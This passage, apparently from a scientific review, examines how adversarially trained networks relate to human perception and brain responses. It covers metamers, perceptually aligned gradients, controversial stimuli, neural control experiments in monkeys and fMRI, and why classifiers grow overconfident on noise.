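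The weak features work like the scattered weights of the grey-speckle detector, which added up thousands of tiny contributions. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that, in this problem, any classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. Real networks also tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs when they become robust.

Standard networks' metamers may look like noise because the networks respond to faint features that people can't see. If so, adversarial training should make the metamers clearer. But the training uses only photographs with small changes, so it doesn't directly constrain how the network responds to noise. Feather and colleagues therefore didn't know what to expect when they tested its effect on metamers.

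### Clearer metamers, up to a point

In tests of five robust networks with the ResNet-50 and AlexNet designs, 20 people per design named the objects in the networks' metamers. They recognised the metamers from every robust network significantly more often than those from the standard network of the same design, and the benefit appeared at the deeper stages.

Feather and colleagues also trained networks on random changes of the same size, but this didn't produce the same benefit. In the grey-speckle detector, the effects of random changes mostly cancelled out. Small random changes almost never mislead the network through the faint features, so training on such changes does little to stop the network using those features.

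Late-stage metamers from the robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. People recognised metamers from the final stage of a robust AlexNet about as often as those from a middle stage of an AlexNet trained on randomly changed images. Adversarial training also made metamers from speech networks easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural speech.

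### Equally resistant, but not equally recognisable

Across 26 image networks, the correlation between how hard a network was to fool and how recognisable its metamers were was 0.73. But the adversarially trained networks were high on both measures and the others were low on both, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that metamers become more recognisable as a network becomes harder to fool.

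Feather and colleagues tested 25 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to adversarial examples. The networks varied considerably both in this resistance and in how recognisable their metamers were to people, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, a moderate link remains possible, but resistance to adversarial examples is a poor guide to which networks have recognisable metamers.

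Two modified versions of AlexNet allow a more direct comparison. One, LowpassAlexNet, smooths its data before the steps that discard some of the numbers. This reduces aliasing, as the altered pooling did in the speech networks. By the sampling theorem, a stage that keeps every second number can faithfully represent only patterns that take more than four numbers to repeat, so finer patterns need to be smoothed away first.

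VOneAlexNet begins with a fixed block modelled on V1, the primary visual cortex. The block's filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, and random noise is added to their outputs during training.

LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet resisted adversarial examples about equally well, and both resisted them and fooling images better than the standard AlexNet. Yet people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. Reducing aliasing improved recognition greatly at intermediate stages but only slightly at the final ones.

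Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable to people for some reason other than the robustness it produces, but they don't identify that reason.

### Gradients that look like objects

An input gradient measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the loss, and it can be displayed as a picture. For standard networks, the picture looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that for robust networks it follows features that people can see, such as the edges of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Gradient searches for images follow the input gradient at every step, so noisy gradients tend to produce noisy images.

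Tsipras and colleagues explain the alignment by shared invariances. People ignore small changes to pixels, and adversarial training forces the network to ignore them too, so it relies on features more like those people use.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested how far the effects of adversarial training extend. They took two photographs and altered the first until the network's activations just before the final layer were close to those for the second. The result often still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard network, but it looked like the second when they used an adversarially trained one. This held even when they started from noise or when the second photograph showed a kind of object missing from the training data. The changes were far larger than those used in adversarial training,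 so training on small changes had also affected the network's responses to very different images.

Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that claims about robust networks resembling human vision rested mostly on such pictures, and called for proper studies with people. When Feather and colleagues ran one, they found that adversarial training did make the images easier for people to recognise, but by less than the pictures might suggest.

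Adversarial training isn't the only way to get aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks with randomised smoothing, which average their scores over many noisy copies of the input:

smoothed score(x) = average of score(x + random noise)

This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues' finding that random changes don't help. The amount of noise probably explains the difference. Kaur and colleagues mainly used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a whole image, that gives a Euclidean distance of about 194, roughly 65 times the limit of 3 common in adversarial training. Noise that strong hides faint features, and averaging the scores removes much of their remaining influence. With less noise, the search tended to scatter parts of the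 target object around the picture, while more noise tended to produce one coherent object.

*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports aligned gradients in networks that were adversarially trained with a low limit on changes to the inputs and were not highly resistant to attack. This is further evidence that a network can have human-like features without being very robust.

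### Sensitivity to changes that no photograph contains

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more mathematical explanation. They treat photographs as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, that takes up a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface and produce another plausible photograph, perhaps of a dog with a slightly longer ear. Most small changes leave the surface and look like noise.

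At any photograph, the gradient g can be split into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. A tiny random change u alters the network's output by about g · u. On average, the square of this effect is proportional to ‖g‖² for the whole change, and to ‖g_off‖² for the part of the change that leads off the surface. Therefore

average squared effect of off-surface noise ÷ average squared effect of all noise = ‖g_off‖² ÷ ‖g‖²

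If the network ignores off-surface noise, this ratio is close to zero, so nearly all of the gradient lies along the surface. A small step along the gradient then changes the photograph into another plausible one instead of adding speckle.

To explain why robust training would have this effect, Srinivas and colleagues consider a simple version that adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the loss. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalty splits as well:

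λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

A classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog. But all the training photographs lie on the surface, so the network can lose its off-surface sensitivity without becoming less accurate on them. The penalty should therefore remove the off-surface sensitivity first.

Srinivas and colleagues observed this order in networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the training, off-surface sensitivity fell while accuracy held up. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most resembled photographs at an intermediate strength. If recognisability also peaks at an intermediate strength, that could help explain why the most robust networks in Feather and colleagues' comparison didn't have the most recognisable metamers, but nobody has tested this.

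The evidence has gaps. Srinivas and colleagues scored the gradients with LPIPS instead of human viewers, and they didn't prove that adversarial training must remove off-surface sensitivity first. The equation holds only for tiny changes near a photograph, but a metamer search starts from white noise, far from the surface, so the gradient there may not lead towards anything recognisable.

### Changing what people see

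If the gradients of robust networks point to features that people use, changing a picture along those gradients should change what people see in it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this on 119 people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

The pictures were photographs that a gradient search had altered by up to a fixed Euclidean distance. The largest distance in the main comparison was 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of up to 30 don't stop people from recognising the object. The search was guided by a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions, trained with distance limits of 1, 3 and 10.

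Some searches were only for changes that would move the network away from the correct category. At a distance of 30, changes found using the network trained with a limit of 3 led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. Changes found using the standard network had very little effect on people's choices.

The 90% figure alone doesn't prove that people saw anything else, because guessing among nine categories is wrong 89% of the time. The other searches tried to change the image into a chosen category, such as a dog into a bird. When the same robust network guided these searches, people chose the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance, so they had evidently seen something that fitted it. Searches guided by the standard network had no such effect, and neither did blending the photograph with a real picture of the target while staying within the same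 distance of the original.

The searches also worked when they started from noise. People chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. As with fooling images, people can pick the right label from a short list without seeing a clear object.

Some mismatch remained. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second robust network with the same design. Networks trained with a limit of 3 or 10 were much better guides than the one trained with a limit of 1, and 3 was slightly better than 10. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that more robustness helps only up to a point.

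The experiment shows that robust networks can find changes that matter to people, but not that the networks draw the line between two categories where people do. A change that makes a picture much more like a bird can cross both the network's line and people's, even if the two lines are far apart.

### Making two networks disagree

Researchers can locate such differences by searching for images that two networks classify differently. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gave these images their name. A person can't agree with both networks, so each answer counts against at least one.

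Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. Golan and colleagues started from noise and used a gradient search to raise the score

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if each network detects its own digit and rejects the other's. The probabilities for different digits didn't have to add up to 100%, so a network could report that an image contained no digit at all. People could do the same when they rated the images. This avoids Firestone's complaint about forcing a classifier to pick from a fixed list.

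Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits with the judgements of 30 people, and seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs with those of 60. The images they generated using pairs of standard classifiers generally meant nothing to people. One of the digit classifiers detected digits in the noise even though its training had included images without digits.

Adversarial training brought digit classifiers closer to human judgement. When one of the two models was a classifier trained against changes of limited Euclidean distance, the images contained traces of digits, and people tended to agree with that classifier. But the best predictors of people's answers were models that had also learned what images of each category, or images in general, look like. No model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

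### Where robust networks and people draw the line

Even when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable to people. This shows a mismatch between the networks and people, but it only indirectly tests where they draw the line between two categories. A classifier learns to tell objects from one another, not from noise, and people have no clear way to categorise an image in which they see no object.

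In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for controversial images that contained objects. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L.

They searched through BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It turns 128 random numbers and a choice of category into a picture, and can also mix categories.

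1. Choose two classifiers and a different target category for each, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Propose 22 sets of 130 numbers: 128 for the generator's random input and two for the mixture of the target categories.
3. Generate a picture from each set and show it to both classifiers.
4. Score each picture by −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car), where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' confidences. The score is close to zero only if both are nearly certain of their own targets.
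5. Propose new sets near the best ones, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The search never changes pixels directly, so it can find only images the generator can make. Reznik and colleagues also limited the 128 numbers to about the size used in training the generator. This is why the images contain object-like forms instead of speckle. Some are strange or ambiguous, but people classified them fairly consistently.

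The eight categories formed 56 ordered pairs, and the four classifiers formed six pairs. Three images for each combination made 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two target categories and stating their confidence, so ten people judged each image.

| Images | Predictor of one person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Made to target the classifier | Each of the four classifiers | 48.6–51.3% |
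| The same images | Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |
| Made to target other classifiers | Each of the four classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| All images | 17 other robust classifiers, on average | 67.3% |
| All images | Another person, on average | 81.3% |

The four targeted classifiers agreed with people no more often than a coin toss would, and people's uncertainty doesn't explain this. Agreement was only 45.3% to 54.5% when all ten people gave the same answer, and 48.0% to 52.6% when people said they were certain.

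The design fixes the average of the four scores at about 50%, however good the classifiers are. The two targeted classifiers give opposite answers to every image, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. No classifier did much better than the rest, which the design did not guarantee.

If one of the four classifiers had captured the average person's preferences, the experiment would have revealed it. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. For each classifier in turn, they replaced the people with simulated ones whose choices followed that classifier's preferences, with enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. The classifier that the simulated people followed scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images that targeted it, about as well as the human majority had predicted real people's choices. Targeting a classifier therefore does not force its score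 down to chance.

The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap between classifiers and people, because they played no part in making the images and nothing fixed their average score. A classifier and a person agreed 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time, so the classifiers differed from people more than people differed from one another. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share an alternative way of sorting the images.

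Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the search chose images that robust classifiers disagree about. The 17 are also robust classifiers, some with similar designs, and there was no equivalent search for images that people disagree about. The 14-point gap applies to these images and would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

The difference between the 17 and the targeted four suggests that part of the mismatch is specific to each network, as with metamers.

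These classifiers were trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per colour value to a photograph, and the generated images were not confined to that range, so these findings do not mean that adversarial training failed at its task. They are also compatible with the results of Gaziv and colleagues, since a network can share many of the features that people use and still weigh them differently when a picture contains some from each category.

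Reznik and colleagues also checked whether the more robust of the 17 classifiers agreed with people more often, and found no significant link. All 17 had been trained against the same kind of change, so other kinds of robustness might give a different result.

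## Tests of synthesised stimuli on brain recordings

Neuroscientists usually rate a network as a model of the brain by fitting an encoding model to its activations. For each recording site, the encoding model predicts the response to a photograph or sound as a weighted sum:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + constant

Regression finds the weights from some of the stimuli, and the network's score is how closely the predictions match the responses to the others.

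Feather and colleagues compared such scores with how often people recognised the networks' metamers. The scores for the image networks came from recordings of macaque visual cortex. Those for the speech networks came from human auditory cortex, measured with fMRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. Neither comparison showed a significant link. A network could predict brain responses well and still have late-stage metamers that looked or sounded like noise.

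Those scores came from responses to natural photographs and sounds, so they contain almost no information about how the brain would respond to stimuli such as late-stage metamers. To find out whether a brain shares a network's odd responses, researchers have to synthesise stimuli from the network and record the brain's responses to them.

### Driving monkey neurons

Two groups published early tests in 2019. In one, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images for neurons in V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway. At most recording sites, these images produced higher firing rates than natural images had. The group only partly succeeded in controlling neighbouring sites independently. MIT News called the study the most rigorous test of such models at the time.

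Ponce and colleagues had an image generator propose pictures and used the neuron's own firing, rather than a model of the neuron, to determine which ones the search built on. This method finds images that excite a real neuron, but it can't show whether a network would have predicted them. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* describes later work in which Wang and Ponce let a macaque's neural activity steer two generators. Steering was easy when a neuron's preferences lined up with a direction in the generator's space of possible images, and much harder otherwise.

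Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, aimed to move a neuron's firing up and down in planned steps, a harder and more precise target than strong firing. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, whose metamers people find easier to recognise. The recordings came from face-selective patches of inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway.

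1. Record the responses to 800 photographs and fit an encoding model from each network.
2. Choose the five recording sites with the most reliable responses.
3. Take ten photographs. For each site and each network, alter every photograph by gradient search into 11 versions, with predicted responses from well below to well above that of the original.
4. Show the altered photographs to the same monkey the next day, and correlate the planned steps with the actual firing.

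The search used no image generator, so every change to a photograph came from the encoding model. Although the two networks had predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well at many sites, the photographs altered using them were not equally effective.

| Mean correlation between planned and actual firing | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
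| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in firing that is linearly related to the planned rates. In the first monkey, this is roughly 73% for the robust network and 22% for the standard one. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect. It would still be 1 if firing always rose by exactly a tenth of the planned amount. These figures therefore show that firing tended to rise with the planned rates, but not that it reached them.

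According to *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), an earlier abstract on the project, the robust network strengthened whole contours in the photographs, such as the curves of a face, while the standard network mostly changed textures, such as fur.

Prince and colleagues also made controversial images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses, and results from the second monkey were consistent.

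These comparisons rest on two networks and ten sites, all in face patches. The networks' tie on natural photographs doesn't seem to result from the choice of regression. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) describes fitting both networks with two kinds of regression, one of which sets many weights to exactly zero. All four resulting models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

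In a wider test by the same group, Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports recordings from five macaques, in IT and two earlier visual areas, and encoding models from ten networks. Apart from AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but only the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed firing as planned, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The first result is therefore much less likely to have been peculiar to ResNet-50. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from the Kempner Institute, presents the fuller study, in which the planned firing rates extend far beyond a neuron's usual range.

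*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites work in which researchers trained networks to match responses in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which made the networks harder to fool and made them agree more with people. It also cites evidence that robust networks may still not use human-like features unless researchers train them to.

### Sounds that separate two models

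Researchers can design images for a single neuron, but an fMRI scan of the auditory cortex measures hundreds or thousands of voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), too many to design a separate sound for each. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, therefore looked for one set of sounds for which two models would predict different responses throughout the auditory cortex.

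The researchers used a network trained to recognise words against background noise, and a robust version trained on altered cochleagrams. For each voxel, they fitted an encoding model from each network, using the layer that best predicted the voxel's response. With natural sounds, the two networks predicted voxel responses almost equally well. Their predictions were also nearly the same, about as similar as those of one network fitted twice on different sounds.

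Nearly identical predictions can't have very different scores. If two models' predictions have a correlation of ρ with each other, their correlations with any measured response can differ by at most

√(2 − 2ρ)

At ρ = 0.99, the two models' scores can differ by at most 0.14, and in practice the difference will usually be much smaller. At ρ = 0 the limit is 1.41, so one model can score very well and the other very badly. A fair comparison therefore needs sounds that lower ρ.

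Skrill and colleagues searched for such sounds by minimising a sum of penalties over all voxels. One penalty was the squared covariance between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions do not tend to rise and fall together. A set of identical sounds would also have zero covariance, but it would be useless for the test. The search therefore also penalised, at half the weight, the squared difference between the variance of each model's predictions and a target five times the variance for natural sounds. This favoured sounds that would produce responses varied enough for a scanner to pick up.

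The synthesised sounds included speech-like sounds, gliding tones, pulsing noise and dense clouds of tones. To check that the disagreement wasn't limited to the brains used in the search, Skrill and colleagues calculated both models' predictions for 20 other people. The two models' predictions were less correlated for the synthesised sounds than for natural sounds in nearly every voxel.

Skrill and colleagues then scanned six new people. The weights still came from natural sounds, and on other natural sounds the two models again did about equally well. On the controversial sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the robust model did slightly better than it had on natural sounds. They attribute this slight improvement to the larger variation in the responses.

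The penalties apply equally to both models, so they don't explain why the robust one scored higher. The standard model's near-zero score still doesn't measure how well it does on sounds in general, because the search selected sounds on which at least one model had to do badly. The comparison also isn't a very hard test of the robust model, since pairing it with a different model might lead the search to sounds on which it fails.

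Two studies suggest that the auditory cortex's responses to such strange sounds are still informative about ordinary hearing. In a later study of the method, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found that responses to natural and synthetic sounds share a simple organisation, which the robust model reproduced. The robust model also predicted responses to the synthetic sounds substantially better in every region they tested. *Deep sound synthesis matched to brain activity* (2026) describes sounds synthesised from patterns of cortical activity. These were acoustically unlike natural speech and music, but people's brain responses and judgements grouped them into similar categories.

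### How an accurate model can be a poor guide

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, based on the regression, for three observations from the monkey experiments. Models that predict neural responses well may control them badly. Those that control them badly tend to add fine detail that has little effect on the neurons. Some models that can't produce effective images can still predict which of another model's images will be effective.

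Take a neuron that responds to one feature of an image, its broad shape, and ignores another, its fine detail:

response = 1 × shape + 0 × detail

Across natural images, shape varies a lot (standard deviation 1) and detail hardly varies (standard deviation 0.01). The two vary independently. Model A has the correct weights, 1 for shape and 0 for detail. Model B has a weight of 1 for shape and 3 for detail.

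On a natural image, B is wrong by 3 × detail, typically about 0.03. The variance of that error is 0.0009, compared with 1 for the response, so B explains 99.9% of the variation in the response. With ordinary noise in the recordings, nobody could tell A from B.

Now use each model to increase the response. A gradient search changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Let the total change have length 1:

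| | Change in shape | Change in detail | Predicted increase | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

Model B predicts a response to its own images three times as large as model A predicts for its own, but the neuron's actual response to B's images is only a third as large as its response to A's. Most of the change in B's images is in detail, which is moved 95 times as far as it usually varies, and the neuron does not respond to detail. B can still predict responses to A's images well, because those images differ only in shape, and B's weight for shape is correct.

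Noise in the recordings can easily produce a wrong weight of 3. In ordinary regression, with independent features, the typical error in a weight is

noise ÷ (√number of images × standard deviation of the feature)

With 800 images and noise of 1, the typical error is 0.035 for shape and 3.5 for detail. The experiments used ridge regression, which also penalises the sum of the squared weights. With a penalty strength of 1, the typical error for detail falls to about 0.26, which would nearly fix the problem in this example. But a real encoding model uses thousands of features, many of which hardly vary, and small errors in their weights can add up as they did in the grey-speckle detector. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict how the number of images, the number of features and the noise determine which combinations of weights are most likely to be wrong.

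The same arithmetic can reproduce the collapse on controversial sounds. Suppose a search for stimuli on which A and B disagree finds a set in which

detail = −shape ÷ 3 + z

where z varies independently of shape. B's prediction is shape + 3 × detail, which comes to 3z, and z has nothing to do with the neuron's response. B's correlation with the neuron is now zero, while A still predicts it perfectly.

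The formula for the error implies that if researchers also recorded responses to 800 images in which detail varied as much as shape, the typical error in the weight on detail would drop from 3.5 to 0.035. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, built a model of V4 by alternating between recording and training. This lets researchers choose new images after seeing one version of a model, then use the responses to correct it.

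The regression account is a simplified linear theory and does not explain why adversarial training helps. A plausible link is the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that robust networks are less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural photographs. If such changes barely affect a network's features, a wrong weight on those features is less likely to misdirect the search.

### Faint changes that move real neurons

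Brains can respond to faint changes in an image. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a network model to make changes to photographs that the researchers judged nearly imperceptible. The altered photographs strongly changed the firing of chosen sites in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

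In one set of tests, the aim was to excite one of seven recorded sites without affecting the other six. Each site picks up signals from several neurons, and the rates below are averages over 50 altered photographs.

| Target site | Range for unaltered photographs (spikes per second) | Average for altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

At the first two sites, the average response to altered photographs was stronger than the response to any original. Responses at the other sites changed little. Each photograph needed its own pattern of changes. When Gaziv and colleagues used the model to look for a single pattern that would work on any photograph, the predicted effect was about zero.

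Targets that combined several sites were harder to reach. Across four such experiments in three monkeys, firing moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the size of the unintended changes. The model had predicted larger intended changes and fewer unintended ones, but its predictions of which targets would be easiest to reach were largely correct.

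Gaziv and colleagues also spelled MIT in neural activity. They divided the university's logo into 11 columns, treated each column as a pattern of activity to add to the recorded population, and altered photographs to produce that pattern. The monkeys saw sequences of eight crops from everyday scenes, at about the pace that eyes move around a picture. The measured activity, averaged over 96 crops for each column, formed a recognisable logo.

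McNeal and Murty (2025), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, fitted encoding models to human fMRI responses and searched for image changes of up to 3/255 per colour value that would alter the models' predictions. All the models predicted responses to new photographs well, with correlations above 0.46, but they also all often gave very different predictions for two images that looked the same to people. The models differed much more in this sensitivity than in accuracy, with a variance between models of 0.025 for sensitivity and 0.002 for accuracy on a normalised scale.

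The models therefore differ in their sensitivity to small alterations, but this alone doesn't establish which is closest to the brain. A model that changes its prediction for a nearly invisible alteration is wrong only if the brain's response stays the same, and in monkeys some such alterations change the response a great deal. Recordings of the brain's responses to the altered images would show which model is closest.

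An earlier paper, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, reports that making the encoding models themselves robust through adversarial training reduced their accuracy in predicting brain responses. This doesn't contradict the results of Prince and colleagues or Skrill and colleagues, who took networks that had already undergone adversarial training on object or word recognition and then fitted them to brain responses in the usual way.

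### Synthetic images for human brain areas

Researchers can also search for images that activate a particular area of the human brain. BrainDiVE does this by combining an encoding model of fMRI responses with a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns noise into a realistic picture. *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, a set of conference abstracts, reports a test in which 12 new people viewed BrainDiVE's images in a scanner. The images produced strong responses in the targeted areas, and these responses were more selective for the areas' preferred categories than responses to natural images were.

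As with other pictures made through a generator, it is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the encoding model. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* avoids this problem by not using a generator. TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses across the cortex from the activations of a video network. The search was for a still image whose predicted response was high in one area and low on average elsewhere. A mild penalty on the strength of the image's component waves discouraged fine texture.

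The search produced dense fields of small edges for V1 and larger curves for V4. For MT, which responds to motion, it produced still images with streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and jaw lines, while those for an area that responds most strongly to scenes contained only parallel lines. The patterns were similar across five random starts for each area, but the researchers had replaced one of the five displayed face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced.

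TRIBE v2 predicts a response of 0.34 to the synthetic face and 0.08 to a photograph, but this fourfold difference depends on a single portrait. When the search ran in colour, it added a fine pink and teal texture over the face, and the researchers attribute part of the predicted response to that texture. They tested the images only in the model. The face shapes suggest that the model has learned something true about the face area, but it is unknown whether a real face area would respond to the synthetic face four times as strongly as to the portrait, or even just as strongly.

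## Competing explanations of the divergence

The regression theory of Wang and colleagues explains how an encoding model can put too much weight on fine detail that a neuron doesn't respond to. It takes the network's features as given, so it doesn't explain why a network responds to speckle as it does to a photograph of a dog. Researchers have proposed several explanations for that, most of them developed for adversarial examples. An explanation of why a faint change misleads a network may not cover fooling images, which aren't based on a photograph, or metamers, which reproduce a photograph's activations.

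### Training that never includes noise

A classifier that learns from photographs pays no penalty for labelling speckle "dog", because its training set contains no speckle.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for networks built from weighted sums, pooling and ReLUs. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every label score is a linear function of the input.

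Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels tie for the highest rate, one label's lead over all the others grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that label approaches 100%.

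A network with two inputs and two labels is enough to show this:

score of "cat" = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

score of "dog" = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

Start with the input (1, 1) and multiply it by α:

| α | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% cat |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% each |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 88% dog |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 99.97% dog |

Beyond α = 1, the "dog" score rises twice as fast as the "cat" score. The input (10, 10) is bigger than (1, 1) but no more like a dog.

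Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax is a common way to reduce confidence, but it only delays its rise as inputs move away from the training examples. Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, avoid this rise because their scores depend on how close the input is to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the labels get nearly equal confidence.

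Pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. They therefore tested classifiers trained on four image collections. They scaled up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, then reduced any pixel value above the maximum to the maximum. For every collection, the standard classifier was still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

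They also included noise in the training, which is the most direct test of this explanation. The table gives the average confidence in the top label for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ten labels, this confidence can't fall below 10%. In the last column, a gradient search has changed each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence.

| Training | Test photographs | Noise | Noise after the search |
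|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Photographs and noise | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Photographs and searched noise | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

Training a classifier on noise corrected its response to noise of that kind, but a short search nearby still found images that it accepted. Running the search during training largely solved this problem without reducing accuracy on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues may have had so little success in retraining their digit classifiers because each new network was trained only on the finished images that had fooled earlier ones.

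The benefit carried over unevenly to other images. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on searched noise had an average confidence of 26% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 80% after ordinary training. On photographs of classrooms, which also belong to none of its ten classes, its average confidence was about 74% with either kind of training. On adversarial examples made from the test photographs, training on searched noise lowered its average confidence from 100% to 63%.

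The theorem explains none of the results for metamers, whose label scores are about as high as those of the original photographs. It also explains little about encoders, because cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. Even if the embedding grows without limit, its similarity to a target doesn't have to rise. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's transformers, DINOv3 or ViT-B/16, because they contain operations that are not linear within regions, yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the classifiers in *SPOOF* to fool with static.

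The broader idea, that training on photographs leaves the response to noise undetermined, does fit encoders. SimCLR's training only compares photographs with one another, so it doesn't determine how the encoder should represent noise. If this is right, the problem comes from training only on photographs and doesn't depend on learning to separate classes.

This idea is hard to refute because it is consistent with almost any response to noise. It also does not explain why adversarial training, which adds no examples of noise, makes metamers easier to recognise.

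### Networks that discard too much

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the divergence to what networks ignore. Using an invertible network, they made images with the visible content of one photograph and the exact label scores of another. They trace this insensitivity to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalises low confidence in the correct label. Once a few features are enough to pick the label, using the rest does little to reduce the loss.

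In an experiment with handwritten digits, researchers added a single pixel to each training image, in a position that gave away the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on these images. When the researchers removed the pixel, it got 73.8% wrong, although the digits were as legible as before. The network had learned to classify the images mainly by the pixel's position rather than the digit's shape.

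The invertible network makes it possible to say where the ignored information goes. Let s be its label scores and r the remainder, which plays no part in the label. Since the network loses nothing,

I(label; image) = I(label; s) + I(label; r given s)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Cross-entropy encourages the network to increase the first term on the right, but doesn't stop it from leaving information about the digit in the remainder. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to read digits from the remainder alone, it did even better than the label scores.

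They then changed the loss so that a second classifier tried to identify the digit from the remainder and the network learned to make it fail. After this training, swapping the remainders of two images changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. In the single-pixel test, the invertible network's error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

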